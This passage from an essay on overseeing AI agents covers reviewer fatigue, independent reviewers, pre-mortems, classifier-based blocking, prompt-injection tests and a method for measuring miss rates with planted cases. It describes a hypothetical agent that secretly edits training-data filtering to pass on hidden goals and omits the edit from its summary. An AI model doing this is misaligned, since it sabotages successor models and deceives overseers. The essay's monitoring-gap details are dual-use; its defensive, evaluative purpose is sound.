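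A more basic problem with reviewing finished work is that it comes too late to prevent anything irreversible. A company could let agents work in batches on copies of its data and require a separate decision before any change reaches the original. Anthropic's classifier already applies a similar restriction to sending secrets outside the company. It never approves this by default, so users who want to do it must leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves. This makes them act deliberately rather than click through another prompt, at least as long as they rarely need to do it.

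### Rotation and breaks

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, after which they take a break or change tasks. The limit seems to come from laboratory research like Mackworth's clock experiment. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested the limit at an international airport for four months. One group could screen for up to an hour at a time and averaged 35 minutes per session, while the other kept to the usual 20 minutes and averaged 21.

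Screeners working long sessions caught 85.5% of planted threats, and those working short sessions caught 85.7%. Within the long sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners had many images a minute to inspect. Differences between individual screeners explained over five times as much of the variation in detection as time, workload and the other measured conditions combined. Choosing and training good screeners may therefore matter more than rotating them. Screeners in the long sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, which probably helped. But in *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance*, security officers did equally well in an hour-long simulation whether they worked straight through or took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes.

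Breast screening research has had similar results on a much larger scale. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analyzed the mammograms of more than a million women, read by 360 experts who set their own pace. The experts found cancers at the same rate over as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also got faster, and the share of women they sent for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start of a session to 3.2% by the 200th case. In a trial, the second expert read each batch in reverse order so that the two wouldn't be most tired on the same cases. This made no difference in short sessions.

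After a break, the experts went back to sending more women for further tests. Breaks may therefore restore people's willingness to raise an alarm more than their ability to recognize a danger. Sending fewer women for tests was harmless here because the experts still found the cancers. In a similar Norwegian study, however, the number of cancers found fell slightly over the first 100 cases.

These results come from trained people whose whole job is to look. The coding testers' performance declined much more, and engineers may be more like them than like radiologists. But at best, rotation keeps everyone fresh, and the testers caught only 17% even when fresh. Letting reviewers choose their own breaks would be easy, but a company short of reviewers has little reason to impose a strict 20-minute limit.

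Rotating reviewers between teams every few months might also help, because a new reviewer may not have come to accept earlier odd behavior as normal. None of these studies tested this.

### Reviewers with no stake in approval

The person who approves an agent's work often needs it finished, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. The argument for this is strong in theory. The US Navy's submarine program follows this rule and has a very good record, but nobody knows how much the rule contributed to it.

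Separating the two jobs may also explain part of the gap between the coding testers and the people who had only to judge requests.

Reviewers outside the launch team may not know things that the engineer who started the work does, such as whether a database is live. Having no stake in the launch, they may also have no stake in preventing a disaster, and they need the authority to stop the launch. A developer could test this design by giving reviewers inside and outside the launch team the same two safety reports, one sound and one with a serious planted flaw. Separating review from the launch team is worthwhile if the outsiders object to the flaw more often than the insiders do, but object to the sound report no more often.

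### Imagining that it has already failed

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and writes down why. Before a release, an AI developer's staff might imagine that a year has gone by and the model has helped someone cause an epidemic, even though it had passed every safety test. Each person then explains how that happened. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularized the method, argues that pre-mortems make it safer for people with doubts to speak up.

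Collins points out in *The premortem* that there is little academic research on the method. Klein's 2007 article cites one experiment, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989. They found that people came up with about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might happen. A longer list can contain more bad ideas, so this doesn't show that people became 30% better at identifying the correct reasons, as people sometimes claim.

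A pre-mortem is still worth an hour because it could make up for a weakness of planted tests. Planted tests improve detection only of the kinds of danger someone has thought of, and a pre-mortem can help a team think of more. The team can easily check afterward whether the list of dangers led to a new test, a new planted case or a change to the release. If it led to none of these, the pre-mortem probably wasn't worth the time.

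### Letting software decide

For routine commands, the best-supported change is to let software decide instead of the person. In the coding study, Anthropic's classifier did far better than the testers. If either the software or the tester could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, barely more than the software's 89% alone. If the tester could have overruled the software's rejections, they would have stopped only the 137 commands that both rejected, or 13%.

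Who makes the final decision therefore matters more than whether a person is involved. Letting a person add objections does no harm beyond the time it takes, but letting them approve commands that software has blocked may cancel most of the protection. People would presumably check a command more carefully if they knew software had blocked it, so the actual loss would be smaller. But when Anthropic's classifier blocks something, Claude sometimes asks the user to approve it, and nobody has published how often users approve dangerous commands.

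One weakness of software is that it makes the same mistakes everywhere. Tired engineers miss different things, but an attacker who finds a command that the classifier accepts can use it against every customer. In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded with the classifier on. But those attacks had been designed to work on an older model, and a determined attacker would design new ones.

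The other loss is skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which people who no longer do a task become worse at taking over when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is happening to people who supervise agents, and suggest that these supervisors regularly do some of the work without AI. An engineer who never reads commands will be a poor judge of the unusual command that the software refers to them. But approving 97% of prompts without reading most of them doesn't maintain that skill either, so a company may lose less skill than it fears by ending the prompts. It could use some of the time saved to have engineers practice on difficult cases.

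### Deciding whether to keep a practice

None of these designs works well enough everywhere for a company to adopt it and stop checking. A four-step procedure can show whether a particular practice deserves its place:

1. Name the catastrophe the practice should stop, in enough detail to write an example.
2. Find the last decision it changed.
3. Plant examples and measure how many people miss, with an upper bound on the true rate.
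4. Keep, change or drop the practice by a rule written down before the results arrive.

Suppose a developer's staff read 50 flagged transcripts of internal agent activity each week. They need a more specific target than "misbehavior", such as an agent that secretly alters the next model's training data so that the new model will share its hidden goals. Someone can write a sample transcript in which the agent, while fixing an unrelated bug, edits the program that filters training data and leaves the edit out of its summary. If nobody at the company can write such a transcript, reviewers have little chance of recognizing a real one.

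Next, the company looks for the last time a transcript led someone to take action, such as removing an agent's access or delaying a training run. Suppose it finds one case from eight months ago. That case shows that the review can matter, but it is little evidence of what the review misses. Finding no case would be a warning sign, though the agents may just have behaved well.

The company then plants two transcripts a week for 30 weeks. It inserts them before the software sorts the logs, because a reviewer can't catch what never arrives. It also runs the response as a drill, so that staff have to stop a simulated agent. The results here are invented:

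| Stage | Planted cases remaining |
|---|---|
| Inserted into the logs | 60 |
| Software puts them among the transcripts people read | 30 |
| Reviewers judge them dangerous | 24 |
| Staff stop the simulated agent in time | 18 |

The reviewers missed 6 of the 30 planted cases they saw, or 20%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be higher. The 95% upper bound is about 36%, meaning that reviewers with that miss rate would do this well or better only about one time in 20. Even if they had missed none, the 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of 10% (3/30). The company should also count how many harmless transcripts the reviewers called dangerous, because they could catch every planted case by calling every transcript dangerous.

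Suppose the company had decided in advance to keep the review unchanged only if the upper bound was below 25%. The review fails that test, and the table shows that the company should improve the sorting before giving reviewers more training, even though training would be the natural response to a poor result. With perfect reviewers, staff would stop 22 or 23 of the 60 planted agents instead of 18. With better sorting that brought 45 of the plants to the reviewers, staff would stop 27, even if the reviewers didn't improve.

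Second, the company could train reviewers just before the weekly reading by giving them half an hour of old cases, half of them dangerous, and telling them the answers. Chen and Howe note that the effect of such a session wears off within a few dozen cases, which is about as many as these reviewers have to read. The company would keep this practice separate from the 60 planted test cases, as Epping and colleagues advise, because a test full of dangerous cases would make reviewers look more alert than they are in an ordinary week. It should also test reviewers on at least one kind of sabotage that the practice never covers.

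The review would be worth dropping if it added nothing. Perhaps software could have suspended all 24 of the agents that reviewers caught, without interrupting much legitimate work. The company could test this by stopping the review in alternate months while still planting simulated cases, much as the construction project did with its hazard cards. If staff stop as many simulated agents without the review as with it, the reviewers' hours should go to the stage that loses the most cases.
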